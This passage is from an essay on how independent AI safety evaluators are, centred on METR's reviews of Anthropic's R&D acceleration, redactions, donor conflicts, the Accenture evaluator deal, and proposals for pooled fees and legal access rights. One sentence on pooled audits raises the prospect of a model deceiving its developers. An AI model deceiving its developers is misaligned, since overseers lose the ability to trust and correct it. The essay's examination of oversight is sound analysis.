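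Anthropic's public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would naturally have imagined a figure well below 2, and would not have known that the company was unsure whether the true figure was below 2 at all. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, and judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

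METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

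Most of the measured evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch developed to combine many tests into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

These reviews are evidence against the idea that METR flatters Anthropic. METR found a counting error, called the company's reasoning inadequate and challenged the wording of a public claim two weeks before the shares began trading. A critic could fairly reply that METR accepted the company's main conclusion both times, and that investors may be pleased to hear that Anthropic is speeding up. But METR explained why it agreed, and in May its reasons included evidence it had gathered itself.

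The reviews are still a weak test of whether donors' stakes matter, because nobody outside METR knows how much of its budget comes from people with a stake in Anthropic. If the figure is 5%, METR's toughness is weak evidence of how an evaluator that gets 80% of its budget from such people would behave. A better test would compare how METR treats Anthropic with how it treats companies in which its donors have no stake. METR's Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, was a good opportunity for this comparison, but METR tried not to encourage readers to compare the companies.

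### The redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it had been free to share its main conclusions about risk.

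These terms are much better than those Epoch accepted for FrontierMath, which for a time prevented it from naming OpenAI. Readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, but they can't weigh it themselves. This matters here because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have arrived at 1.3 from the same data.

Anthropic's reason for wanting to remove details of how it speeds up its research is hard to judge from outside. Those details could help rivals move faster, which might well make AI more dangerous. They are also valuable trade secrets, so the company would want to remove them even if it had no interest in safety.

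In this case, at least, Anthropic's control of access limited what the public learned, and there is no sign that money did. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. The same text would have been removed even if no donor had held Anthropic shares. An evaluator with a large endowment and no friends at the company would have had to accept the same terms or go without access.

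Access can also affect what an evaluator writes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR offered companies a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without METR announcing it, and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It lists these cuts among the choices that its relationships with the companies may have affected. Any careful author cuts such claims, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to find more claims indefensible. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

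In October 2026 Anthropic expanded METR's access by giving six METR employees company equipment, office space and internal tools, but it kept the authority to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and Gyges objects that METR is too small for the task and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. The second objection is more serious because METR could hire more people but can't guarantee its own access.

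### Standards for independence

METR helped write AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation's independence, access and transparency. Companies have begun to publish conditions too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

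A shared standard makes it harder for a company to choose the most lenient evaluator. Its main weakness is probably that, like journals' disclosure rules, it would miss a funder's own shareholdings. To address this, the standard could require evaluators to name every donor who provides more than, say, 5% of their income, and to state any large holding the donor has in the company under review. Some donors would find this awkward, but many of them already ask AI companies to be more open.

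The way evaluators now work also makes operational independence difficult. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices and use Anthropic's equipment, which is probably the only way they can see what they need to.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture shows how far practice can be from such principles. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It said that pooled or government funding would be better but does not exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the two companies had agreed to co-invest in a centre that designs products for Accenture's clients.

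Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of it. By that measure, Accenture depends on Anthropic far less than a small nonprofit would. But Accenture also sells its clients services built on Claude, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could cost it much more than the evaluation fee.

### Pooled fees and public money

The best evidence for pooled fees comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the system for some of the factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central pool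 and having other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories then polluted less.

AI companies could pay into a similar pool in proportion to their revenue or computing power. An independent board could assign the evaluators, so no evaluator would need a company it had just criticised to hire it again. Four companies paying $50 million a year each would match what Anthropic alone may spend on Accenture.

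The comparison with Gujarat is limited because a judgement about whether a model might one day deceive its developers is hard to repeat. Anyone with the right instrument can repeat a measurement of chimney smoke, and repeated measurements helped make the auditors honest. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A pool also doesn't remove interests that all the companies share. If an evaluator concluded that nobody should build the next generation of models, every contributor would want that conclusion to be wrong.

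Governments already provide some of the money for safety evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute supports METR, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Public money doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price, but governments hope for economic growth from AI and can change their priorities, as happened with the Turing Institute. An evaluator with money from two or three governments would be more secure than one that relied on a single ministry.

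### Access that a company can't withdraw

Neither pooled fees nor public money would have changed what Anthropic redacted. To change that, an evaluator needs rights that don't depend on the company's goodwill. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But Stanciuc points out that nobody has yet set rules on how much access these evaluators should get or which findings they must disclose.

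A law could give accredited evaluators a right to examine specified kinds of information, such as internal test results and records of safety incidents, and forbid companies from ending an assessment because they expect unfavourable findings. This access would create a security problem. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A company with valuable secrets could reasonably insist that evaluators protect those secrets as well as it does.

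Redactions would still be necessary, but the company need not make the final decision on them. A second evaluator with the same access, or a small public body, could check whether each one was justified. The company could also agree to release most of the redacted material after 12 or 18 months, when it would be less useful to competitors. Readers could then check whether the redacted evidence supported METR's estimate, and whether Anthropic had removed it for the reason it gave.
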